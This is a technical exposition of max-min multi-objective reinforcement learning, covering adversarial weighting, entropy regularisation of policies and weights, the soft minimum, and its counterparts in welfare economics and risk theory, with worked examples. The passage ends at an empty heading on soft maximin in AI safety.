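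Each optimal weight is also the rate at which the best attainable minimum rises with a small bonus on that objective. If every policy received a small bonus δ on the first objective, the best attainable minimum would rise by 0.2δ. The same bonus on the second objective would raise it by 0.8δ. The second objective has the larger weight because it is harder to improve.

### The shape of L

Park and colleagues prove that L is convex and piecewise linear. For a single policy, the weighted value Σ_k w_kV_k(π) is linear in w, so with two objectives its graph is a straight line. L at each w is the height of the highest line there. Halfway between two weight vectors, each line's height is the average of its heights at the two ends, and neither of those is above L. L at the midpoint therefore cannot be above the average of L at the ends, so L is convex. It has finitely many straight pieces because,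 for each w, some deterministic policy is optimal, and there are finitely many deterministic policies.

In the example, B's line falls from 1 to 0 as w_1 goes from 0 to 1, while A's rises from 0 to 4. The higher of the two lines at each w_1 forms a V with its lowest point at w_1 = 0.2.

The adversary's problem is much easier than the agent's because L is convex. Every local minimum of L is a global one, so an adversary that keeps moving downhill in small enough steps will get close to the bottom. Wherever a single policy is best, the gradient of L is that policy's value vector, so the adversary can lower L by moving weight from objectives that are doing well to those that are doing badly. However, each exact evaluation of L(w) requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. L also has no gradient at the sharp corner at the bottom of the V, where more than one policy is optimal.

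### Why not fix the weights from the start?

Even if the weights (0.2, 0.8) are right for the two-action example, the designer faces two obstacles to dropping the adversary and training on 0.2r_1 + 0.8r_2.

The right weights depend on facts the designer doesn't have before training. If action A gives rewards (a, 0) and action B gives (0, 1), the optimal first weight is 1/(1 + a), which the designer can't set without knowing a. Even a small error can leave one objective with nothing. Suppose the designer assumes a = 4 and uses the weights (0.2, 0.8). If a is really 4.1, the weighted reward is 0.82 for A and 0.8 for B, so the agent always chooses A and the second objective gets nothing. If a is really 3.9, the agent always chooses B and the first objective gets nothing. In a larger problem, the weights depend on every trade-off that the dynamics allow. At a traffic junction, they would depend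 on how many cars arrive on each road and how fast the queues clear. Park and colleagues make the same point geometrically. Weights that look sensible can leave one objective very low, depending on the shape of the set of achievable values, which nobody knows beforehand.

The other obstacle is that even if the designer guesses the weights exactly, they don't determine which policy the agent should choose. With w = (0.2, 0.8), A, B and every mixture of them have a weighted reward of 0.8, so the agent has no reason to prefer p = 0.2, which gives a minimum of 0.8, to p = 1, which gives a minimum of 0. Park and colleagues show the same problem with White's three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The dual correctly gives equal weights and the correct max-min value, but an agent that then picks a single best action will always take the first or always take the second, and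 get a minimum reward of 0.

An objective whose maximum reward is low makes the indifference worse. If we give the two-action example a third objective that always receives 0.5, the adversary's best choice of weights is (0, 0, 1). The weighted reward is then 0.5 whatever the agent does, so it doesn't help the agent choose an action.

A saddle point restricts the policy more than its weights alone do. Every p is a best reply to (0.2, 0.8), but (0.2, 0.8) is a best reply only to p = 0.2. If the agent drifts to p = 0.5, its values become (2, 0.5), and the adversary gains by moving weight to the second objective. B then becomes the better action, which pushes p back down. Byeon and colleagues prove that the policy in any saddle point is a max-min policy. The adversary cannot lower the payoff, so the payoff equals the policy's lowest value. No other policy can have a higher minimum, because none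 earns more against the same weights. An adversary that keeps responding therefore supplies information that constant weights leave out, although the process may converge slowly or cycle. The alternative is to break the tie with an entropy bonus, so that the weights determine a policy.

### What a single reward can express

Replacing the weighted sum with another reward function of the current state and action would not overcome the limits of constant weights. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if any such function ranks all policies in the same order as a given multi-objective criterion, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. For the max-min objective, this is possible only if one objective is lowest, or tied for lowest, under every policy, so that the other objectives never matter.

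The value of any single reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so if two policies tie, every mixture of them has the same value. The main difficulty is that the max-min objective lacks this property. In the two-action example, always choosing A and always choosing B both score 0, but a mixture of the two reaches 0.8.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one by Harsanyi. He assumed that the preferences of a group and of its members all follow expected utility theory, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He showed that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Extending this result to reinforcement learning takes extra work because there can be infinitely many histories, and an agent can produce only the distributions over histories that the environment allows.

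The result rests on two assumptions that a designer might want to relax. The first is that the reward has to reproduce the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one. Skalse and Abate defend this by arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. If the reward only had to make one particular deterministic policy optimal, a suitable reward would always exist, because it could give 1 for the action that the policy takes and 0 for any other. This does not help in the two-action example, because the max-min policy randomises, and any single reward that makes p = 0.2 optimal makes every other p optimal too.

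The second assumption is that the new problem keeps the same states, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor. This matters more for the outcome version of the objective, which averages the lowest return of each run. If the state recorded past rewards, a designer could give the agent its lowest total as a reward at the end of a run of known length, and an ordinary algorithm could maximise that. No such reward captures the max-min objective, because it depends on averages across runs, which a single run doesn't reveal. In Skalse and Abate's illustration, the agent's best choice depends on how much of each reward it has already received. This fits the outcome version better, since the max-min objective needs no memory.

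Although the agent has a single weighted reward at each moment, the theorem does not apply to the game because the weights change as the agent's policy changes.

### The adversary as doubt about the true reward

The weight player appeared in reinforcement learning well before the recent work on fairness between objectives. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire study an agent that learns by watching an expert, without being told the reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown non-negative weights. The agent picks a policy to maximise its advantage over the expert, and the environment picks the weights to minimise it. Without an expert, the expert's term drops out, which leaves the max-min objective with features in place of objectives.

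This gives the weights a second interpretation, in which a designer cares about only one reward but is unsure which mixture of the K signals it is. The max-min policy then has the highest guaranteed return. In the two-action example, it earns 0.8 whatever the true weights are, while always choosing A earns between 0 and 4, depending on the weights.

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a matrix game with one row for each of the K features and one column for each deterministic policy. The matrix is usually far too large to write down, because even ten states with four actions each give 4^10, or about a million, columns. Multiplicative weights doesn't need the full matrix. Each round only requires solving an ordinary single-reward problem and evaluating the resulting policy. The number of rounds grows with log K, compared with K log K for the earlier method of Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng.

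The output is a list of policies. The agent picks one at random at the start and follows it throughout. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) turn such a list into a single policy by averaging the occupancy measures and computing the action probabilities from the average. They also solve the problem directly using the floor-raising linear program with the expert's values subtracted, and this method was up to 100 times faster in their experiments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) still use the adversarial approach in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They analyse a game in which one player chooses a reward and the other chooses a policy with an entropy bonus, and they show that the reward player's problem is convex.

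### Thresholds, and adversaries that move more often

Constrained reinforcement learning also attaches a multiplier to each objective, so its algorithms can look much the same. There the designer singles out one objective to maximise and sets thresholds for the others, for example

maximise V_1 subject to V_2 ≥ b.

The usual method maximises V_1 + λ(V_2 − b), while a second player chooses the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 to minimise it. The designer sets the threshold b, whereas the floor c in the max-min program is a variable, and the term in c forces the weights to sum to one. No such term limits λ, which is zero if the constraint is easy to meet and grows without bound if no policy can meet it. The max-min problem avoids this because it always has a solution.

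With a threshold of b = 0.5 in the two-action example, the best policy has p = 0.5 and values (2, 0.5). The multiplier is λ = 4, because raising V_2 by one unit lowers V_1 by four. Dividing the pair (1, 4) by its sum gives (0.2, 0.8), the adversary's weights in the max-min game. The trade-off is the same in both problems because all the achievable values lie on one line, but the policies differ because the threshold determines which point on the line the constrained problem selects. The policies would coincide at b = 0.8, but the designer would have to know the max-min value in advance to set that threshold. With b = 1.5, no policy meets the threshold and λ grows without bound. The same limits on single rewards apply to constrained problems. Skalse and Abate show that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward ranks policies the way a constraint does.

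The max-min adversary is also much weaker than the opponents in some other games, such as the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, in which both players act in every state. The adversary here chooses w once for the whole process and cannot adapt it to what happens. Giving it more freedom would change the agent's objective. If it could choose the weights at the end of each run, it would put all the weight on the lowest return, and the agent would be maximising the outcome version. If it could choose new weights after every action, it would put all the weight on the lowest reward at each step, and the agent would be maximising the expected sum of those minimums.

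## Entropy on the policy

Even with the right weights, the agent can end up without a good policy. White's three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Under equal weights the first two tie at 1.5, so the agent has no reason to split its choices evenly between them.

Park and colleagues solve this by rewarding randomness. They add the entropy of the agent's action choice in each state it visits, multiplied by a coefficient τ:

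max_π [ min_k V_k(π) + τH̄(π) ], where H̄(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t H(π(·|s_t)) ].

A policy that always takes the first action receives no entropy bonus, while one that chooses between the first two actions with equal probability receives τ log 2 per step, so the two policies no longer tie.

### The soft Bellman equation

Start with a single decision and constant weights. If action a has the weighted score q(a), the agent maximises Σ_a π(a)q(a) + τH(π). Let Z = Σ_a exp(q(a)/τ), and let p(a) = exp(q(a)/τ)/Z be the softmax probabilities. Taking logarithms gives q(a) = τ log p(a) + τ log Z, and substituting this into the agent's goal gives

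Σ_a π(a)q(a) + τH(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖p).

The KL divergence is zero only when π = p, so the softmax policy p is the unique optimal policy, and its objective value is τ log Z.

With many steps, an action's score must include what happens afterwards:

q(s, a) = Σ_k w_kr_k(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a)v(s′).

Repeating the calculation in each state gives the soft Bellman equation and its policy:

v(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(q(s, a)/τ), π(a|s) = exp((q(s, a) − v(s))/τ).

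The ordinary Bellman equation has max_a q(s, a) in place of the log-sum-exp. To solve the soft version, the agent can start with any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. If the guess is wrong by at most ε in every state, the next one is wrong by at most γε. Each weight vector therefore has exactly one solution v and one optimal policy. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the same holds for any strongly convex penalty on the policy.

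Park and colleagues reach the same equation through the linear program. Without entropy, the optimal policy may use any action whose score equals v(s), and w and v don't determine how often it uses each one. With entropy, setting the derivative with respect to d(s, a) to zero gives τ log π(a|s) = q(s, a) − v(s), which determines every probability. This argument relies on the entropy term being concave in the occupancy measure. The term need not be concave in the action probabilities. Müller and Cayci (2024) show this for the equivalent KL penalty with a two-state process in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*.

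### How the cure works in the examples

In White's problem the optimal weights stay at (1/2, 1/2) by symmetry. The softmax policy gives each of the first two actions a probability of

p = 1/(2 + exp(−1/(2τ))),

and gives the rest to the third. Each objective receives 3p + (1 − 2p) = 1 + p per step.

| τ | Probability of each of the first two actions | Probability of the third | Lowest expected reward per step |
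|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.339 | 0.322 | 1.339 |
| 1 | 0.384 | 0.233 | 1.384 |
| 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 1.498 |
| Limit as τ → 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Entropy is not as simple a fix as the symmetric case suggests, because it breaks ties in favour of the most random policy, which need not be the max-min policy. In the two-action example, A and B tie at the weights (0.2, 0.8). If the designer keeps those weights and adds entropy, the agent chooses each action with probability 1/2, however small τ is. The values are then (2, 0.5), so the minimum is 0.5, below the 0.8 that the max-min policy achieves.

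The adversary must therefore choose its weights for the game with entropy. In this example the new first weight is (1 − τ log 4)/5, or about 0.172 at τ = 0.1. B's weighted reward then exceeds A's by τ log 4, so the softmax policy chooses B four times as often as A. This gives p = 1/5 and restores both values to 0.8. The adversary can offset the entropy bonus until τ reaches 1/log 4 ≈ 0.72, where the first weight reaches zero. At τ = 1 the agent chooses A with probability 0.269, and the minimum falls to 0.731.

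### One bonus for all objectives

Byeon and colleagues write the regularised value of each objective as V_k(π) + τH̄(π). The bonus is the same for every k, so it cannot change which objective is worst under a given policy, but it can change which policy the agent chooses, because a policy with a lower minimum can score higher if it has enough extra entropy. This is why White's third action gets a probability of 0.233 at τ = 1, although the max-min policy never uses it.

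The entropy bonus also breaks ties between policies with the same minimum, favouring the most random one regardless of fairness or efficiency. Suppose one action gives rewards (1, 1) and another gives (1, 3). Every policy has a minimum of 1, so the regularised policy takes each action with equal probability and has values (1, 2). This policy is unique but not Pareto optimal, because always taking the second action would give (1, 3). Avoiding dominated policies still requires leximin or a small bonus on the sum of the values.

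### A smooth problem for the adversary

With entropy, the function that the adversary minimises becomes

L_τ(w) = max_π [ Σ_k w_kV_k(π) + τH̄(π) ].

L_τ is still convex, because the bonus only raises each policy's straight line by a fixed amount. But the stochastic policies now matter too, and together their lines trace a smooth curve. In the two-action example,

L_τ(w) = τ log( exp(4w_1/τ) + exp(w_2/τ) ),

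which looks like the earlier V with a rounded bottom.

Park and colleagues prove in general that L_τ is continuously differentiable. The soft Bellman equation is smooth in both w and v, and discounting ensures that a small change in w produces a unique, smooth change in v. The gradient is the value vector of the softmax policy for w, without the entropy bonus. In the two-action example, moving weight from the second objective to the first changes L_τ at the rate 4p − (1 − p). This rate is zero when the two values are equal, so the adversary's best weights lead to p = 1/5.

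A smaller τ makes the bend sharper. At the curve's lowest point in this example, the slope changes at a rate of 4/τ as w_1 changes, which is 40 at τ = 0.1 and 400 at τ = 0.01. The policy's sensitivity to w_1 grows in the same proportion. If the first weight is 0.01 too high, then at τ = 0.1 the probability of A rises from 0.2 to 0.29 and the minimum over objectives falls to 0.71. At τ = 0.01, the probability of A rises to 0.97 and the minimum over objectives falls to 0.03. A very small τ therefore brings back much of the fragility of weights without entropy, even though the optimal policy is unique.

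The value of L_τ is better behaved than its slope. Park and colleagues show that if no weight changes by more than ε, L_τ changes by at most ε max_{s,a} Σ_k |r_k(s, a)|/(1 − γ), regardless of τ.

### The bias from τ

Let M(π) = min_k V_k(π), let π* be a max-min policy, and let π_τ be the policy that is optimal with entropy. With |A| actions, the entropy at each step lies between 0 and log|A|, so H̄ lies between 0 and log|A|/(1 − γ). Therefore

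M(π*) ≤ M(π*) + τH̄(π*) ≤ M(π_τ) + τH̄(π_τ) ≤ M(π_τ) + τ log|A|/(1 − γ).

The middle step holds because π_τ maximises the regularised goal. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that entropy lowers the minimum V_k by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ). The regularised game's value can also exceed the true max-min value by up to this amount, so a designer should measure the V_k without the entropy bonus.

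The bound is often loose. In White's problem at τ = 0.1, it allows a loss of 0.110 per step, but the actual loss is 0.0017. Keeping the entropy of π* in the chain of inequalities, as Müller and Cayci do for a single reward, gives a tighter bound. In White's problem, π* has entropy log 2 per step, so the tighter bound is τ(log 3 − log 2), or about 0.041.

Müller and Cayci prove that with a single reward, the loss shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ/τ) as τ falls, where Δ is a problem-dependent constant. Their theorem does not cover the max-min game, in which the weights also change with τ, but White's problem follows the same pattern, with a loss of about exp(−1/(2τ))/4 for small τ.

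Park and colleagues also consider penalising KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, which changes the soft Bellman equation to v(s) = τ log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s, a)/τ). Entropy corresponds to a uniform reference, and they prefer it because the agent doesn't have to learn or store a reference policy. The bias depends on the reference. For a single reward and at most H remaining steps, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a KL penalty with coefficient τ lowers the optimal value by at most τH log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability the reference gives to any available action. For a uniform reference, this bound is again τ log|A| per step, but it is much looser if the reference nearly rules out an action.

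In their traffic-light experiments, Park and colleagues keep τ at 0.1 in the learning update and lower a separate exploration temperature from 5 to 0.1 over the first 10,000 steps. Lowering the exploration temperature makes the agent's behaviour less random but does not remove the bias from the update. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the bound on this bias is about 13.9. The worst road under their method has a return of −1,455, so the bias is probably small by comparison if training used the same reward scale.

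### Entropy as protection against a wrong reward

An entropy bonus is equivalent to adding −τ log π(a|s) to the reward for each action. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states more generally that a regularised decision process is an ordinary one with a modified reward. Several researchers have interpreted this modification as a second adversary changing the reward after seeing the policy.

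Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that expected reward plus entropy equals the policy's worst expected reward over a set of reward functions that depends on the policy. The set limits changes to the reward only on average, so an adversary can concentrate its changes on the states the agent visits most. For τ = 1, the worst reward is r(s, a) − log π(a|s).

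Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, generalise the idea to any concave function of the occupancy measure. They show that a policy that is optimal with regularisation is also optimal without it for a reward an adversary chooses. The adversary minimises the agent's best attainable return plus a penalty for departing from the original reward. With entropy, this penalty grows exponentially as the adversary lowers rewards.

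Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, point out a problem with the plain entropy version. Since log π(a|s) is never positive, the adversary's modified reward is never below the original, so the policy is "robust" only to increases. They recommend using KL divergence from a uniform policy instead. This changes the agent's goal only by a constant and leaves the best policy the same, but it gives a more useful guarantee. If the adversary reduces the reward for action a by Δ(a), its limit in each state is

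Σ_a (1/|A|) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

The adversary can lower some rewards only if it raises others, and it cannot lower any reward by more than τ log|A|. The worst change for an agent with a given policy is Δ(a) = τ log(|A|π(a|s)), which penalises the actions that the agent favours. In White's problem at τ = 1, this change lowers the weighted reward of each of the first two actions from 1.5 to 1.359 and raises that of the third from 1 to 1.359. The agent is then indifferent between all three actions, as expected at a Nash equilibrium. Any other change the adversary is allowed to make leaves the softmax policy with an expected weighted reward of at least 1.359.

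The experimental evidence for robustness varies in strength. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four simulated control tasks, and only those with an entropy bonus did well under the worst-case reward. That reward includes the same −log π term that those agents had trained on, so the result mostly confirms that training worked. A more independent test used a simulated robot inserting a peg into a hole. When the researchers moved the hole 1.5 or 2 cm in the most damaging direction they could find, only the agent trained with entropy still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole.

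The peg test changes the environment rather than the reward. In *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games*, Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019) likewise treat entropy as protection against a wrong model of the environment when a player cannot specify the possible errors. Eysenbach and Levine find that robustness requires a fairly large entropy coefficient. Staying close to the max-min policy generally requires a small one, so the two goals conflict.

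The reward adversary also differs from the weight player in that it can change the reward separately for every state and action, but only within a limit that shrinks to zero as τ does. The weight player chooses one set of weights for the whole process and can only reweight the K rewards the designer supplied. If the weights have no entropy term of their own, the weight player can put all the weight on the worst objective without penalty, whatever the value of τ.

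Policy entropy therefore cannot replace the weight player. In the two-action example with equal weights and no weight player, the agent chooses A with probability 0.818 at τ = 1, and the values are (3.27, 0.18). At τ = 0.1, it chooses A almost every time, and the second value is almost zero. The policy is robust to small errors in the average of the two rewards, but the average is the wrong goal for a designer who cares about the minimum.

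## Entropy on the weights

With entropy only on the policy, a small change in the policy can move all the weight from one objective to another when the two are close. To prevent such jumps, Byeon and colleagues add −τ_w H(w) to the payoff, where H(w) is the entropy of the weights and τ_w is the weight entropy coefficient:

max_π min_w [ Σ_k w_kV_k(π) − τ_w H(w) ].

The weight player minimises the payoff, so the entropy term gives it an incentive to spread the weight across objectives. The earlier method GGF-PPO corresponds to τ_w = 0, where nothing slows changes in the weights. To isolate the effect of τ_w, we assume for now that the policy has no entropy bonus.

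### The soft minimum

The weight player's best reply follows from the same calculation as the softmax policy, with −V_k as the score of objective k. With Z = Σ_k exp(−V_k/τ_w) and q_k = exp(−V_k/τ_w)/Z, the payoff becomes

Σ_k w_kV_k − τ_w H(w) = −τ_w log Z + τ_w KL(w‖q).

The best reply is therefore w = q = softmax(−V/τ_w). Every objective gets some weight, and an objective that is 0.69τ_w ahead of another gets half as much. Against this reply, the learner's payoff is the soft minimum:

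S(V) = −τ_w log Σ_k exp(−V_k/τ_w).

To see how close this is to the true minimum m, note that the sum contains exp(−m/τ_w) and K − 1 other terms, none of them larger. The sum therefore lies between exp(−m/τ_w) and K exp(−m/τ_w), which gives

m − τ_w log K ≤ S(V) ≤ m.

S equals the lower bound when all the values are equal, and it approaches the upper bound when one objective is far below the rest. As τ_w goes to zero, both bounds converge to the true minimum.

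As τ_w grows, S falls without limit, but adding the constant τ_w log K corrects for this without changing which policy is best. The result is −τ_w log((1/K) Σ_k exp(−V_k/τ_w)). For large τ_w, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

S(V) + τ_w log K ≈ V̄ − Var(V)/(2τ_w),

where V̄ is the average of the K values and Var(V) is their variance. The variance term vanishes as τ_w grows, which leaves the plain average. With a large τ_w, the agent therefore maximises the average with a small penalty for inequality between objectives.

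The order of play still doesn't matter, because the new term is convex in w, the payoff is still linear in the occupancy measure, and the minimax theorem extends to such payoffs.

### The two-action example

The values in the two-action example are (4p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of A. Raising p changes the soft minimum at the rate 4w_1 − w_2, so at the best p the weights must be (0.2, 0.8). For the weight player to choose those weights, the first value must be ahead by τ_w log 4. Setting 5p − 1 = τ_w log 4 gives

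p = (1 + τ_w log 4)/5 ≈ 0.2 + 0.277τ_w.

| τ_w | Probability of A | V_1 | V_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit as τ_w → 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.339 | 1.35 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.477 | 1.91 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.755 | 3.02 | 0.25 |
| 2.89 or more | 1 | 4 | 0 |

When τ_w is about 2.89 or higher, the agent always chooses A, as it would if it maximised the equal-weight average. The second objective then gets no reward, although the weight player is still part of the game.

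Weight entropy changes the policy and leaves the weights at (0.2, 0.8), whereas policy entropy, for moderate τ, changed the weights and left the policy at p = 0.2. Weight entropy doesn't replace policy entropy, because a learner given only the weights (0.2, 0.8) is still indifferent between A and B.

The coefficient τ_w is therefore a value judgement as well as a training setting, because it determines how much of the worst objective the agent will give up for gains elsewhere. The bounds on S limit the sacrifice. If π* is a max-min policy and π_w maximises S, then

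min_k V_k(π_w) ≥ S(V(π_w)) ≥ S(V(π*)) ≥ min_k V_k(π*) − τ_w log K.

In the example, the loss is 0.277τ_w until the policy reaches p = 1, which is below the bound of 0.693τ_w. If the policy is also regularised with entropy, the total loss is at most τ_w log K + τ log|A|/(1 − γ). Only the second term contains 1/(1 − γ), because τ_w trades entropy off against whole returns, while τ trades it off against single rewards. A τ_w of 1 is large in this example but tiny for a junction whose returns are in the thousands.

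Byeon and colleagues observe that the regularised solution is close to the max-min one if both coefficients are small enough. However, their convergence theorem requires τ_w to be above a large bound, so it may not cover the small values that keep the two solutions close.

### Why a smoother game is easier to learn

In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) train one agent on several tasks, and an adversary chooses how often the agent practises each one. They give three reasons not to concentrate on the worst task alone. First, the worst task keeps changing during training, which makes the problem unstable. Second, practising only that task may not improve performance on the others. Third, if the agent rarely practises a task, the estimate of its performance on that task becomes unreliable.

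Their remedy is a KL penalty that pulls the practice frequencies towards equality, which leads to the same softmax formula. They derive the penalty from a limit on how far the frequencies may be from equal, with the temperature as the multiplier on that limit. A designer could therefore choose the limit and let it determine τ_w. They also enforce a minimum frequency for every task, because softmax can produce probabilities very close to zero.

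The entropy term can also be understood as a limit on the adversary's skill. In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025) train a simulated four-legged robot against an obstacle that moves to block it. At a high temperature, the obstacle moves almost at random. The researchers lower the temperature towards zero as the robot improves, so the robot eventually faces the worst case. With the same schedule for τ_w, training would start near the average of the objectives and end near the max-min objective.

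Smoothing also speeds up optimisation. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare a hard maximum of several losses with its log-sum-exp version in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*. For convex losses, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps with the hard maximum and 1/ε with a suitably smoothed one. This guarantee does not extend to neural network policies, whose returns are not concave in the network's parameters.

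Lin and colleagues also tested both versions on supervised learning. On NYUv2, a collection of indoor images with three prediction tasks, the hard maximum scored 5.67% below separately trained networks, and the smoothed version scored 8.54% above them. The score is an average over tasks, so part of the gain could come from smoothing, which moves the objective towards the average loss. This is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because training on the equal-weight average scored only 0.88% above the separate networks.

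A further test compared four smoothing levels on five engineering problems. The smoothed version did better than the hard maximum in 19 of the 20 combinations of problem and level, but no single level was best for every problem. Gradually lowering the level brought no clear improvement.

### Pareto optimality, blocked objectives and duplicates

The soft minimum also removes the ties that weaken the max-min objective. Its rate of change with respect to V_k is the weight w_k, which is always positive, so the soft minimum strictly increases with every V_k. Every policy that maximises it is therefore Pareto optimal. In the Four-Room maze, (1, 1) and (1, 3) tie under the max-min objective, but their soft minimums at τ_w = 1 are 0.31 and 0.87.

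Maximising S is the same as minimising Σ_k exp(−V_k/τ_w). This sum is strictly convex in V, and the achievable value vectors form a convex set, so all maximisers have the same value vector. The Pareto guarantee can still fail if entropy is added to the policy.

An objective that the agent can't influence adds only a constant term to the sum, so it has no effect on which policy is best. If the two-action example gains a third objective that always receives 0, every policy ties under max-min, but maximising the soft minimum still gives p = 0.2 + 0.277τ_w. This advantage can be hard to realise in training, because at τ_w = 0.1 the third objective gets more than 99.9% of the weight, which leaves only a weak signal from the other two.

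Duplicating an objective can change the solution, unlike under max-min. If the designer records the first objective twice, its term counts twice, and the solution at τ_w = 1 moves from p = 0.477 to p = 0.616. At a junction, the agent may therefore behave differently depending on whether the designer counts each road or each lane as an objective.

For any two value vectors that leximin ranks, the soft minimum gives the same ranking if τ_w is small enough. At ordinary settings of τ_w, it can rank a vector with a slightly lower minimum higher if another objective's value is much larger. For example, leximin prefers (1, 1) to (0.999, 100), but the soft minimum does so only if τ_w is below about 0.0014.

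### The same formula in other fields

Economists, decision theorists and engineers reached this formula by different routes.

| Field | Parameter | What the formula combines |
|---|---|---|
| Kolm–Pollak social welfare | κ = 1/τ_w | People's incomes, or their exposure to a burden |
| Multiplier preferences | θ = τ_w | Utilities in possible states of the world |
| Entropic risk | Risk aversion 1/τ_w | Possible outcomes of a gamble |
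| Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation | μ = τ_w | Shortfalls from ideal values |

In welfare economics, S + τ_w log K is the Kolm–Pollak equally-distributed equivalent, the level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The values (1.91, 0.52) average 1.22, but at τ_w = 1 they are as good as 0.99 on both objectives. *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) uses the measure to decide where to put supermarkets and polling places. If three residents live next to a shop and a fourth lives 400 units away, the average distance is 100. The equivalent distance is 142.9 with mild aversion to inequality and 389 with extreme aversion.

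Horton and colleagues list six properties that such a measure should have. One is that moving a fixed amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one counts as an improvement. Another, the mirror property, requires the same ranking whether the data record a good or the matching burden. At a junction, for example, the designer can record either waiting time or its negative and get the same ranking, as long as the sign of κ changes too. The better-known Atkinson measure lacks the mirror property.

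Multiplier preferences, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001, describe a person who has a probability model but doubts it. The person imagines an opponent who replaces the model with a worse one and incurs a penalty of θ times the KL divergence from the original. If the "states" are K candidate rewards and the original model makes them equally likely, the result is the soft minimum plus a constant. This refines the interpretation of the weight player as doubt about the true reward. A τ_w near zero means that the designer considers every mixture of the rewards possible, while a large τ_w means that the designer is confident in equal weights.

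Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, identifies axioms on choices that characterise multiplier preferences. He also shows how researchers can measure their parameter from people's choices.

In finance, the entropic risk measure is the negative of the same expression, with random outcomes in place of objectives. The resemblance is only formal. Each V_k is already an average over runs, so the soft minimum penalises differences between objectives, not variation between runs.

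Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation applies the log-sum-exp to λ_k(V_k* − V_k), the weighted shortfall of each objective from an ideal value V_k*. When the factors λ_k are all equal and the ideal values are all equal, it gives the same best policy as the soft minimum. If each V_k* is instead the best attainable value for its objective, the scalarisation becomes a soft version of the largest regret, and in the two-action example p changes from 0.2 + 0.277τ_w to 0.8 + 0.277τ_w. Lin and colleagues prove that on a convex Pareto front, varying λ_k can reach every Pareto optimal solution for any amount of smoothing. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) applies the method to reinforcement learning and gives conditions under which it finds all Pareto optimal policies and excludes those that are only weakly Pareto optimal.

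### Shifts, units and the choice of τ_w

Adding the same constant to every objective raises the soft minimum by that constant and leaves the best policy unchanged. In welfare economics, this reflects an absolute view of inequality, in which giving everyone the same extra sum leaves inequality unchanged. On the relative view, inequality stays the same when everyone's income rises by the same percentage. Serge-Christophe Kolm contrasted these views in 1976, and his work stimulated much later research, according to Ebert's *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*.

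In finance, the matching axiom is that a sure payment of one unit lowers risk by one unit. *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk* shows that, in several standard theories of choice, this axiom forces utility to be linear or exponential. Linear utility corresponds to the average, and exponential utility to the soft minimum.

These axioms cover only shifts that apply to every objective. Adding 1 to the first objective alone changes the solution from 0.2 + 0.277τ_w to 0.277τ_w. The choice of τ_w also depends on the reward units, so a designer who multiplies every reward by 100 must also multiply τ_w by 100 to keep the same policy. If τ_w stays at 1, the agent behaves almost exactly like a max-min agent.

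Horton and colleagues handle units by setting κ = αε, where α is the sum of the values divided by the sum of their squares, and ε is a unit-free measure of aversion to inequality. They say the size of ε is typically between 0.5 and 2. Since α depends on the solution, they start from an estimate of α, solve the problem, and solve it again with a better estimate if necessary.

In the two-action example, values of ε in this typical range produce very different policies. The agent chooses A with probability 0.37 when ε = 2 (τ_w ≈ 0.61), and always chooses A when ε = 1 (τ_w = 4). Convention is therefore a poor guide to the right value. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis*, which favours the Kolm–Pollak index for environmental harms, calls for research on the appropriate range.

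A more direct way to choose τ_w is to ask the designer what equal value on both objectives would be as good as (4, 0). An answer of 2 implies maximising the average, and 0 implies max-min. An answer of 1 implies a τ_w of about 1.64, for which the best policy has values of (2.62, 0.35). If the designer finds 0.35 too low, they would need to revise their answer.

### "Soft maximin" proposals in AI safety

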